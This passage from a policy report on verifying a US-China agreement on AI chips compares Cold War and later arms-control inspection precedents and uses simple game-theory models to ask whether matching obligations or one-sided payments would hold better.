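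Attestation raises few national-security objections partly because it requires little of either government. Beijing would learn how many chips American companies owned but could not limit the number, and Washington would get a count of Ascend chips that excluded the Chinese military's. Either government might decide that this information was not worth letting in the other's inspectors.

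## Earlier treaties in which Washington faced its own inspection demands

For most of the Cold War, American negotiators demanded inspections on Soviet soil and Moscow refused, so officials in Washington seldom had to decide what Soviet inspectors could see in the United States. That changed in 1987, when Moscow began to accept inspections.

### The INF missile treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. That March, the United States presented a draft with a detailed inspection plan. A State Department spokesman said it included "inspection and a permanent presence" at key sites, according to Papers Past's *U.S. seeks on-site policing of N-missiles pact*. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), a collection of declassified documents, calls this an "any time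 and place" proposal and reports that Soviet acceptance surprised the Americans. In April, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz an even more thorough inspection system than Washington was prepared for.

American negotiators were already struggling to decide how much inspection was enough. In ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016), one of them recalls that whenever the team closed a loophole, its own members found a way around the fix, until they were "paralyzed". They then also had to consider how the Soviets might use each new inspection right.

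In August the United States sharply cut its inspection plan. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* reported that the new version allowed far fewer surprise visits to suspicious sites and dropped the permanent inspectors at missile factories. The State Department denied that this was a retreat. It said that the two governments had since agreed to ban the missiles completely instead of keeping 100 warheads each, and that a total ban was easier to check. Other officials said the changes removed inspection rights that Moscow could have used for spying. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger shared that worry, and European allies that had agreed to host American missiles had questions about inspections on their territory.

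Both reasons were probably real, but the final treaty dropped visits to undeclared sites. The total ban does not explain this change well, because hidden missiles were the main remaining danger. Time called Reagan's change of position a "retreat on verification" and recalled that he had once attacked Jimmy Carter's SALT II treaty as too hard to verify.

Under the final treaty, inspectors could visit only sites that each government had listed. They checked the initial inventories, watched the destruction of missiles and made a limited number of short-notice visits, starting at 20 a year.

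The treaty also brought back permanent inspectors at one factory in each country. At Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, Soviet workers had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. American inspectors could have a missile canister opened eight times a year to check that it did not contain an SS-20, according to a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The United States had no factory that raised the same problem, so it opened Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, Utah, to Soviet inspectors "for reasons of reciprocity". Hercules, a private contractor, had made motors for the banned Pershing II missile there until June 1987.

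The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* reports that the first 22 Soviet inspectors reached Utah on 2 July 1988. They worked round the clock, patrolled a two-mile fence and checked vehicles leaving the plant, which handled 400 to 500 a week.

Magna is a close precedent for the simplest form of matching obligations. Both governments had the same rights, but the Americans were watching a factory that still assembled missiles, while the Soviets were watching one that had stopped making the relevant motors. Moscow accepted this exchange, which suggests that it placed some value on equal status even when the information had none. But Gorbachev also wanted the treaty for other reasons, including the removal of American missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes.

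The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. One American tally lists 452 inspections by American teams, not counting the permanent monitoring at Votkinsk, and 270 visits by foreign teams to American sites in the United States and western Europe. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001, after 13 years, but the ban on the missiles continued.

Washington had concerns about Russian violations of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty by 2013, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. The United States accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in August 2019. Trump also complained that China, which had never joined, could build such missiles freely. The treaty's inspections had ended years earlier, so inspectors had no chance to detect the Russian missile. A deal on chips would need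 inspections that last as long as its rules. It might also collapse if a country outside the deal became a serious competitor.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Meselson recounts in *Implementing A Global Chemical Weapons Convention* that Vice President George H. W. Bush took an American draft of the treaty to Geneva in 1984. The draft required unimpeded access to any site under a government's control, which people summed up as "anywhere, any time, with no right of refusal", according to a U.S. Army article. A Soviet commentary in the Marxists Internet Archive objected that the inspections would uncover commercial and military secrets. The requirement was also less equal than it looked, because the Soviet state controlled nearly every factory, while most American chemical plants were private.

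In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted challenge inspections without a right of refusal. In these inspections, one treaty member demands a check of a suspicious site in another. Washington again reduced its demand, joining Britain, Japan and Australia in proposing "managed access", which allowed up to six and a half days of negotiation. The Army article maintains that the United States had never wanted an overly intrusive system, but the Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 1996 brief against the treaty, treats the change as a concession that helped speed up the talks.

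Trial inspections helped negotiators work out what managed access should allow. British officials practised inspections at their own military sites in the late 1980s, and Canada and the Netherlands reported on a joint trial in January 1991, according to a document list from the Conference on Disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1989 to exchange data on their stockpiles and hold trial inspections. American intelligence officials later concluded that Russia's data were incomplete, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

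Masahiko Asada, in *The Challenge Inspection System of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains the procedure that the negotiators finally adopted:

1. A government names a site and explains its suspicion. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member executive council votes against it.
2. Inspectors arrive in the country and negotiate the boundary of the area they will inspect. The host can keep them out for up to 108 hours, and with the advance notice it has about five days to prepare.
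3. The host records the vehicles that leave during the wait. Once the inspectors reach the boundary, they watch the exits themselves and can take samples from a 50-metre strip outside it.
4. Inside, the host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to places they pick at random. It must then make "every reasonable effort" to show in another way that whatever it has covered has nothing to do with the suspicion.

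The negotiators could give the host five days to protect its secrets because the most important evidence would still be there afterward. The host could clear out an office in that time, but an expert whom Asada quotes thought that modern equipment could find traces of chemical weapons in a reaction vessel even after extensive cleaning.

American chemical and drug manufacturers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention and strongly endorsed its rules on confidential information. They also stood to lose business if the United States stayed out, because members must restrict trade in certain chemicals with non-members. The Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the Senate rejected the treaty. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies also accepted the inspections, Amy Smithson wrote in *Stay the Course on Chemical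 Weapons Ban*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Some members of Congress still objected that inspectors might learn military or business secrets. The Senate approved the treaty 74 to 26, with 28 conditions, in April 1997, five days before it took effect.

### The exemptions of 1998

Congress then passed the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*. It lets the president refuse any inspection he decides may threaten national security, although the convention gives members no such right. It also forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. Tucker, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, lists a third exemption, which sharply reduced the number of American plants that had to report their work and accept routine inspections.

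Other parts of the act would be useful models for a law on data centres. If a plant's owner refuses entry, the government can seek a warrant. An FBI agent must accompany every inspection team, and inspectors generally cannot look at research, pricing or sales data. A company can claim compensation if an inspector reveals its trade secrets. If a court holds the United States liable for an inspector's conduct, that inspector faces at least ten years of American sanctions.

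Because of the delay in passing the act, Washington did not declare its chemical plants until May 2000, three years late, and inspectors could not make routine visits to them until then. European countries received more than their share of inspections instead, and in 1999 they refused to accept any more until the United States complied. Tucker found that once inspections of American plants began, the companies were generally ready to compromise with inspectors, but government officials insisted on keeping inspectors out of parts of the sites.

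Tucker also argued that India and Russia had begun to copy the American exemptions. India's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* lets the government refuse an inspection it considers contrary to India's national security or economic interests. Those grounds are wider than the American ones, but the Indian clause covers only chemical weapons production facilities, while the American clause covers any site. The timing fits Tucker's argument but does not prove it, since Indian officials may have wanted such a power anyway.

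No president is known to have used the power to refuse, and no government is known to have requested a challenge inspection. The United States accused Iran of keeping chemical weapons but did not request an inspection. In 2003 American officials argued that inspectors would probably find nothing and might wrongly clear a guilty country. Tucker suggested that Washington may also have been unwilling to reveal its intelligence or afraid that Iran would demand an inspection in return.

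For routine inspections, governments found a technical way to protect trade secrets. Tucker's *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* describes software that compares a sample with a database of about 2,000 listed chemicals and their breakdown products. In its "blinded" mode, the software shows the inspector only which of these are present, so it misses any new weapon not in the database. A chip that reported only whether a training run had passed a FLOP limit would protect secrets just as well, but it would also miss any dangerous work that the limit did not cover.

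Despite these problems, the convention achieved a great deal. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in July 2023 under international inspection.

### The offer to open civilian nuclear plants

Twenty years before the INF Treaty, the United States had faced a demand for equal treatment from its allies. In the talks on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it wanted countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), known as safeguards, at all their nuclear plants. Countries with nuclear weapons would not have to. West Germany and Japan, whose companies hoped to sell nuclear technology, feared that inspections would add costs and let foreigners copy their designs, while American competitors faced neither problem.

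On 2 December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect American nuclear plants, except those with direct national-security significance. The offer was meant to show that American companies would share the burden of inspections. Inspections in America could not prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, since the United States already had them and could legally make more. Britain made a similar offer two days later, but the Soviet Union did not until 1982.

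The agreement with the IAEA took effect only in December 1980, 13 years after the offer. Washington gave the agency a list of more than 200 eligible plants, from which the agency usually chose only a handful to inspect at a time, because its budget was small and it had little reason to look for secret weapons production in a country that openly made nuclear weapons. Few American plant owners therefore faced the regular inspections that their German and Japanese competitors did.

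West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976, several years before the American agreement took effect. The promise of equal treatment therefore seems to have mattered more to them than the number of inspections in America. Other concessions also helped, including an arrangement that let Euratom, the European nuclear agency, keep much of its inspection work.

China made a comparable offer in 1985, and its agreement with the IAEA took effect in 1989. Both governments have already admitted international inspectors to civilian plants they chose themselves. Each could do something similar for chips by listing some commercial data centres and letting inspectors choose among them. That might satisfy Beijing if it mainly wanted equal status, but it would learn very little about American computing from a few visits a year.

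### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does not provide for routine inspections. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. The United States had long accused other countries, especially the Soviet Union, of breaking the convention, so one might have expected it to want strong inspections.

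Washington had already tried mutual visits under a 1992 arrangement with Britain and Russia. Western experts visited Russian biological sites, and Russian experts visited American ones, including Pfizer plants. The visits did not settle Western suspicions about Russia, and the three governments never agreed on access to military sites. The experience reportedly made the American drug industry more opposed to inspections. Its trade association opposed routine visits under the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, because a visitor might learn how a company made a valuable drug or even take a sample of the microbe that produced it.

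On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator Donald Mahley told the other members that the United States could not support the draft protocol, even with changes. He said it would do little to catch cheats and would put biodefence work and confidential business information at risk. Washington also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002) write in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* that other governments knew the Americans disliked the text, but few expected them to reject the negotiations as well. In December Washington proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the members suspended their conference for a year.

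The argument about cheating was serious, because a company can use the same tanks to make a vaccine or a weapon, clean them quickly and grow a new stock from a tiny sample. Supporters of the protocol thought declarations and visits would make cheating riskier, though they never expected certainty. They also complained that Washington had helped weaken the draft before calling it too weak.

Washington also had reason to worry about exposing secrets. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small germ plant from commercial parts and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials called the work defensive, but foreign inspectors might have disagreed. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no routine inspections.

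### Comparing the four cases

| Case | American industry | Protection of secrets | Rival's willingness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | One contractor's plant received permanent inspectors | Access only to listed sites | Moscow offered more than Washington wanted | 13 years of mutual inspections |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Supported the treaty | Managed access, plus the president's power to refuse | Moscow accepted challenge inspections in 1987 | In force, with American exemptions |
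| Nuclear safeguards offer | Faced few inspections | Washington chose the eligible plants | Moscow made no similar offer until 1982 | In force since 1980 |
| Biological weapons protocol | Drug companies opposed routine visits | Managed access, which Washington thought inadequate | Mixed views among other governments | Washington rejected it |

Four cases are too few to show which of these factors mattered most, but they offer some guidance about chips. Moscow's willingness made the INF inspections possible, and each time Moscow accepted a broad American demand, Washington asked for less. If Beijing offered to let inspectors into any Chinese data centre in return for the same right in America, Washington might well propose a short list of sites instead.

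Industry support helped get the Chemical Weapons Convention through the Senate, but it did not stop Congress from adding exemptions the companies had not needed. Even if Nvidia, Amazon and the Pentagon all accepted attestation, Congress might give the president the power to refuse inspections. Beijing would then want the same power, and either government could use it to keep inspectors out of the site the other most wanted to see.

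In the three cases where inspections took effect, Washington could keep inspectors out of its most secret sites. That is encouraging for attestation at commercial data centres, but much less so for a cap, because such exemptions could defeat it.

### What is different about chips

Private companies own most of the chips that a deal would cover. The INF inspectors dealt with armed forces and military contractors, which depended on government orders. The chemical treaty is a better comparison, since by late 2006 its members had declared 5,225 plants that made chemicals outside the treaty's control lists. But a cloud company holds the secrets of thousands of customers as well as its own, while a chemical company mostly has only its own. The treaty also made trade easier for chemical companies. To win similar support from industry, a chip deal might need to let members trade accelerators more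 freely with one another than with countries outside it, which would require Washington to relax some of its export controls on China.

Chips are also much easier to move than missiles. An SS-20 was more than 16 metres long, so American inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore any vehicle too small to carry one. An AI accelerator fits in a briefcase, so inspectors at a chip factory would have to rely on serial numbers, production records and random searches, which dishonest managers could evade more easily.

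Rapid chip replacement would make slow negotiations more harmful. The INF Treaty covered a few thousand missiles, and inspectors' work became easier as the two governments destroyed them, whereas companies add millions of chips each year. Nvidia could release 13 generations of chips in the time Washington took to carry out Johnson's nuclear offer, and seven between Washington's signing of the chemical treaty and its first declaration of chemical plants.

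The chemical treaty's lists of controlled substances also became outdated. Members first added agents to the list of the most dangerous ones in 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect. They did so only after an attack in England with a Novichok nerve agent, a type Soviet chemists had developed decades earlier. A chip deal should therefore define the chips it covers by a performance limit, and its members should agree in advance on how to update that limit.

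Computation also leaves no lasting physical traces like those chemical weapons leave in a reaction vessel. An operator with five days' notice could stop a forbidden training run, copy the model to another building and erase the logs. Inspectors might then find 20,000 chips in the right racks, all with valid keys, but no evidence of what they had computed the week before.

Managed access would therefore work much better for counting chips than for checking how companies use them. The host would struggle to remove 20,000 chips unnoticed if inspectors were already watching the exits, and it could cover customers' screens without hiding the racks. To check usage, inspectors would need records that the operator could not change later, such as hashes of the data leaving a cluster, stored outside the operator's control. The recording equipment would have to be installed before anyone became suspicious.

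## Whether matching obligations hold better than a one-sided inducement

After two governments sign a deal on AI chips, each can still cheat or leave. Whether it does so depends on what it would gain, how soon the other would notice, and what it would then lose. A simple model combines these three factors, both for matching obligations and for a deal in which only China adopts the features and the United States pays for them. The model's payoffs are illustrative, since nobody outside the two governments knows how they would value the real gains and losses.

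### Matching obligations as a repeated game

Suppose each government decides every three months whether to comply. Three payoffs matter:

- R is what a government gets per period while both comply.
- T is what it gets per period while it cheats and the other has not noticed.
- P is what it gets per period after the deal collapses.

T is larger than R, since otherwise no government would want to cheat, and R is larger than P, since otherwise no government would want the deal. Governments value a payoff now more than the same payoff later. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period.

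If the other government needs k periods to detect cheating and then ends the deal for good, a cheat gets T for k periods and P after that. Compliance pays at least as well if:

δᵏ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.5. If detection takes six periods, the left-hand side is 0.53 and complying is better, worth 30 over the whole future compared with 28.7 for cheating. If detection takes seven periods, the left-hand side falls to 0.48 and cheating is better, worth 30.9. In this example, the deal can hold if inspectors find a hidden cluster within 18 months, but not if they take 21 months.

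The discount factor can also include the risk that the deal ends for an unrelated reason, such as an election. If that risk lowers δ to 0.8, inspectors have three periods to detect cheating instead of six, because a government that expects the deal to end soon has less to lose by cheating.

The deal can hold with much slower detection if a side gains little by cheating, as with attestation without a cap. With T at 3.2 instead of 5, and δ back at 0.9, complying is better than cheating even if detection takes 22 periods, or five and a half years.

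This game leaves out false alarms. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) mentions earlier work that allows for them, though its own game also ends as soon as an inspector finds a violation. Suppose inspectors had a 2 per cent chance each period of wrongly finding a violation, and every finding ended the deal. The deal would have a 33 per cent chance of collapsing within five years even if nobody cheated. Governments would do better to investigate before retaliating, although that would make k longer.

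### Paying China to comply

Under a one-sided inducement, let c be what compliance costs China each period, including the secrets it reveals and the computing it gives up. Let b be the American payment each period. If China cheats, it saves c and keeps receiving b until Washington notices and stops paying. Compliance pays if:

b ≥ c ÷ δᵏ

With c = 2 and k = 6, the payment must be at least 3.8, nearly twice China's compliance cost. The table uses the same illustrative numbers for both deals.

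| Periods to detection (k) | δᵏ | Does compliance pay under matching? | Smallest payment under an inducement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | Yes | 2.7 |
| 6 | 0.53 | Yes | 3.8 |
| 7 | 0.48 | No | 4.2 |
| 12 | 0.28 | No | 7.1 |

Matching obligations are not inherently more stable than a one-sided inducement. In the matching example, a government that cheats gains 2 per period at first and gets 4 less per period once the other government catches it. Paying China 4 per period when compliance costs it 2 creates exactly the same incentive. The advantage of matching is that each government's compliance rewards the other, so Washington doesn't have to find a payment. If Beijing cared little whether American chips carried the features, most of that advantage would disappear.

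The United States must also want to keep paying. If China would notice a missed payment within one period, the United States must value Chinese compliance at 4.2 or more for a payment of 3.8 to be worth continuing. A deal that costs China only 2 could therefore fail even if it were worth 4 to the United States, because slow detection raises the required payment to 3.8.

The formula for b assumes that Washington can stop paying. A payment of 3.8 per period forever is worth about 38 today, but if Washington paid 38 in advance, China would keep the payment whether or not it complied. Cheating would then save China 2 per period and lose it nothing, however large the advance.

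An H200 in Guizhou keeps working for years after the Commerce Department stops issuing licences, so Washington can't take back the part of the inducement it has already delivered. Suppose half of the 3.8 came from chips China already had. Washington could then withdraw only 1.9, which is less than China loses by complying, so China would gain by cheating even if Washington detected it instantly.

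Rented computing would be an easier inducement for Washington to withdraw. A data centre in Malaysia can cut off a Chinese customer the same day, and many such rentals already depend on an American licence. Chips that stop working when an offline licence runs out would have a similar effect. However, Beijing has limited purchases of the H200 partly to avoid this kind of dependence, so it may place the least value on the inducements that Washington can withdraw most easily.

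### The flexHEG stability model

Aarne and Petrie ask a similar question about a comprehensive agreement enforced or checked by flexHEG hardware. In an appendix to their paper, they model two rival states or blocs, each of which can comply or secretly break the agreement to get ahead in AI. Once one detects a violation by the other, it also abandons the agreement, and they race.

Mutual compliance has a value of 1. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe, such as a great-power war or loss of control over AI, both have a value of 0. With simpler letters than the paper's, let W be the value of winning, D the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and F the chance that the first to defect would win if there is no catastrophe. Neither side gains by defecting if:

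W × (1 − D) × F < 1

Aarne and Petrie use W = 1.5 and D = 0.1 as an example. Complying is then the better choice as long as F is below 0.74, so a government would need odds of about three to one in favor of winning the race before cheating made sense. Fast detection keeps F close to 0.5, because the other side can start racing almost at once.

They set W at 1.5 as a compromise. A state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size might put W between 2 and 10, while one that mainly wanted to keep what it had would put it near 1. For D, they start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median answer was at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They expect the risk to be higher without coordination.

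The result depends heavily on W. If winning were worth 2, a 56 per cent chance of winning would be enough to make defection attractive, unless governments also thought a race more dangerous. The paper also says that compliance is stable whatever F is if D is greater than 1 ÷ W. This looks like a slip, since the condition above gives 1 − (1 ÷ W). If winning were worth 4, D, the chance of catastrophe, would have to be above 75 per cent, not 25 per cent, for compliance to be stable whatever F is.

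The same condition can show whether a government would join at all. Aarne and Petrie argue that even a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race might join. With W = 1.5, that leader does better by joining only if the chance of catastrophe is above about 17 per cent. At 10 per cent, the value they use as an example, racing is worth 1.08 to the leader, slightly more than joining. Racing is worth only 0.27 to the laggard, which therefore has much more to gain from a deal.

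They suggest that the laggard could offer the leader concessions. In this example, a concession worth slightly more than 0.08 would be enough. If the United States is the leader, China would make the concession, whereas the usual proposal is to offer China American chips in exchange for compliance.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge several limits of their model. States would probably rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI. If losing had an illustrative value of 0.3 instead of 0, the highest safe value of F would fall from 0.74 to 0.68. The model also treats every detected violation as the end of the agreement, although a refused inspection is much less serious than a secret data centre. Mutual racing is also stable, because a government that expects its rival to race does better by racing itself, so the model can show why governments might stay in an agreement but not how they would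 reach one.

The model's most important assumption for AI chips is that mutual compliance avoids the major risks. That might be reasonable for an agreement that stopped dangerous training, but counting chips would not prevent a catastrophe. The model therefore offers little direct support for an attestation deal, whose stability would depend more on neither government having much to gain by cheating.

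### Retaliation in kind

Matching obligations let each government respond quickly and proportionately if the other side stops complying. If chips in Guizhou stop answering challenges, American operators can stop answering challenges in Virginia, and both can resume a week later if the cause was a broken cable. Under an inducement, Washington can withhold a payment, but if Washington breaks the deal, China receives no American reports that it could refuse.

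The response is faster if the chips only report and don't enforce anything. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on checking would probably be more stable than one whose rules are built into the chips. A government that secretly defeated built-in rules could race ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted. But relying on checks would leave both countries with many unrestricted chips ready for use, so a collapse could start a very fast race.

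Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines how long retaliation would remain useful. He models a three-year pause in AI development, which is far more demanding than attestation. In the model, computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret programme catches up faster the later it starts. A follower six months behind would need 12 months to reach the leader's level if it started at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it started two years in. The visible gap between the two countries would not have changed in that time.

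With less time to respond, each government needs more monitoring, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, that happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the pause workable for 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the pause from starting. Gan chose the inputs to illustrate the problem, not to forecast dates. Still, the results suggest that a cap would need checks that become faster or cheaper over time.

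At the start of Gan's pause, a 32 per cent chance of catching a secret programme in time is enough to make compliance worthwhile. But at that detection rate, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time, and security officials might not accept that risk.

The threat to retaliate also has to be believable. Gan models a case in which racing from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. The leader would then prefer to keep waiting even after catching the follower cheating, so its threat to restart isn't believable. The pause becomes workable only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a race less dangerous. In Aarne and Petrie's model, greater fear of a race always makes an agreement more stable, because they assume that the injured side will respond. Gan's result shows that enough fear can make an agreement less stable.

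### Would the leader leave first?

In Aarne and Petrie's model, the government that is further ahead has more reason to leave an agreement, because it is more likely to win. A cap would increase that incentive for the United States. American companies would have many chips they could not fully use, and could start larger training runs as soon as the cap ended. China has about a seventh as much computing power and could not respond on the same scale.

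In Gan's model, by contrast, the follower has more to gain from breaking out, because a successful breakout gives either country full control and the follower would otherwise have the smaller share. If the leader would have 55 per cent of the control in a contested race rather than 50 per cent, the last workable date falls from 18.9 months to 10.8. The models differ because Aarne and Petrie link a lead to the chance of winning, while Gan links it to each country's share of control if nobody breaks out.

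Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that America has an advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. The United States might therefore leave an agreement because it expects to win, or China might cheat because it thinks a secret project could change its position.

An inducement could suit this inequality better, because the two governments would not have to accept similar duties. Washington could keep its computing private and unrestricted, and Beijing could ask for something it wants more than a view into American data centres. It would also avoid asking Congress to admit Chinese inspectors. But Beijing would have to rely on every future president and Congress to continue the payments.

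### How reliable would American payments be?

American chip policy has changed often enough to make Beijing cautious. In August 2025, soon after reversing its ban on the H20, Washington agreed to license sales in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue. Fortune (2025) wrote that this turned export controls into "something like a bargaining chip". In December Trump offered stronger chips for a 25 per cent share, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). The November 2026 rule then tightened controls again.

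Congress may restrict what the president can offer, most directly through the AI Overwatch Act. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that Trump has had less room to deliver on his promises since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. In November, Trump suggested that the United States could sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. With a discount factor of 0.9 per three-month period, an inducement delivered in three years is worth 28 per cent of the same inducement delivered today.

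Matching obligations also depend on Congress and the president, but if a statute required attestation on American chips, the features would stay in place until Congress repealed it, and the companies would already have paid to install them. Export licences, by contrast, need new decisions as old ones expire and chips become outdated. A president who disliked the matching deal could still order officials to stop sharing reports with Beijing, so a statute would slow a withdrawal but might not prevent it.

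Access to American chips may also be losing its value as an inducement. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast that Chinese suppliers would take nearly 80 per cent of China's AI server market in 2026, while the foreign share fell from 34 to 21 per cent. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said American negotiators had kept national-security export controls out of the September trade talks. So Washington was unwilling to offer relief from these controls, and Beijing did not mention them in its list of results. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. If that is right, lifting the controls is worth less to Beijing than Washington might assume.

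The evidence is mixed, though, because China still seems to want an end to new controls. Beijing may value a promise of no further restrictions more than a shipment of chips. Washington could withdraw such a promise at any time, which makes it a good incentive in the model but also makes it hard for Beijing to trust.

### The case against chips for safety

Scott Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, rejects trading "chips for safety", a deal in which the United States would ease controls on advanced AI chips and China would promise stronger safety measures. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, written just before the May summit, Singer (2026) argues that Washington should refuse such a deal in 2026, as it did in 2024. He also considers a grand bargain to end competition over AI neither realistic nor desirable.

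Singer gives little direct argument for this, but his account of the 2024 talks in Geneva suggests one. The United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift export controls. Singer thinks China now takes those risks more seriously, citing the Shanghai AI Lab's own tests for them. If both governments already have reasons to prevent a disaster, Washington would be offering Beijing an inducement to do something it should want to do anyway. Beijing might also learn to delay safety work until someone offered something in return.

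That reasoning works well for testing advanced models, which is the subject Singer wants the two governments to discuss. A Chinese developer that finds a dangerous flaw in its own model makes China safer. But China gains no comparable safety from letting American inspectors count its Ascend chips, so it would need another reason to agree. That reason could be a payment or the same features on American chips. Singer's case against inducements is therefore weaker for chip features than for model testing.

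### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was largely a one-sided inducement, because it limited Iran's nuclear programme but set no limits on American nuclear plants. Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. Iran also removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and gave international inspectors wider access. In return, the other governments lifted many economic sanctions.

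Negotiators had considered the order in which each side would act. Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium first, and the other governments lifted the main sanctions in January 2016, once inspectors had confirmed Iran's first steps. Iran then regained access to tens of billions of dollars of its own frozen money, which worked like an advance payment. But most of the expected benefit was future trade, which governments could stop again. A "snapback" clause let a single party restore UN sanctions, and Russia and China could not veto the move.

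The United States, which was providing much of the sanctions relief, was the first to leave the Iran nuclear deal. Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main limits. European governments stayed in the deal but could not persuade many companies to trade with Iran and risk American penalties. Iran kept within the limits for about another year, then began exceeding them in July 2019. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. This fits the inducement model, in which compliance stops being worthwhile when the inducement disappears.

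Inspections have since become part of a much larger conflict. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In November 2026 the IAEA still had no access to those sites and could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Iran told the agency that inspections could not resume while the United States threatened to attack it, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

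The one-sided structure was only one reason for the Iran deal's collapse. Trump objected that some limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. Limits on American enrichment would not have answered any of these objections. President Obama had also made the agreement without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty, and no Republican senator supported it. The United States and Iran had been enemies since 1979.

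China also has much more leverage than Iran did. After 2018, Iran could resume enrichment but do little direct harm to the American economy. China can restrict minerals that American factories need. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to end in late November 2026, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. A president tempted to withdraw an inducement from China would have to consider the risk of losing those minerals, so the inducement could last longer than Iran's did.

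### Inspections between Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil have kept matching obligations for 35 years without either country paying the other to comply. Both had secret uranium enrichment programmes under military rule, and both had refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered unfair to countries without nuclear weapons. In July 1991 they promised to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created a joint agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors check the other's sites.

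The arrangement has survived financial crises and presidents from opposing parties in both countries. It also survived a dispute over secrecy in 2004, when Brazil would not let IAEA inspectors see its new centrifuges at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, because it wanted to protect the design. Brazil and the agency eventually agreed on checks that left much of the machinery covered. A chip deal would need similar compromises over a root of trust or a customer's data.

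Argentina and Brazil had begun building trust before they created the agency. Military rule ended in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and the new civilian presidents soon agreed to cooperate on nuclear energy. Each then visited an enrichment plant that the other country had kept secret. Foreign suppliers were also reluctant to sell nuclear technology to countries that refused full inspections. So the agency may have lasted partly because relations between the two countries were already improving.

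The two countries also had relatively little to gain from cheating. Neither had a nuclear weapon, was far ahead, or expected a war with the other. In the repeated game, the payoff from cheating (T) would have been close to the payoff from mutual cooperation (R), so even slow detection could have kept both countries in the deal. Slow detection might also be enough for attestation without a cap, but probably not for a limit on training runs if the American and Chinese governments thought those runs could decide which of them led the world in AI.

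The two cases appear to favour matching, but their other differences could explain the outcomes just as well. The INF Treaty also had matching obligations, and it ended amid American accusations of Russian cheating. One-sided payments have sometimes lasted. From 1991 the United States paid Russia and other former Soviet states to dismantle nuclear missiles and secure dangerous materials, and Congress funded that work in Russia for about two decades. Those payments bought visible results, such as a missile cut into pieces, whereas payments under a chip deal would have to maintain compliance indefinitely.

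### Matching features with a side payment

A mixed deal would put the same or equivalent features on American and Chinese chips and add a payment to whichever government had the weaker reason to comply. If China receives b per period as well as the benefits of matching, compliance pays for it when:

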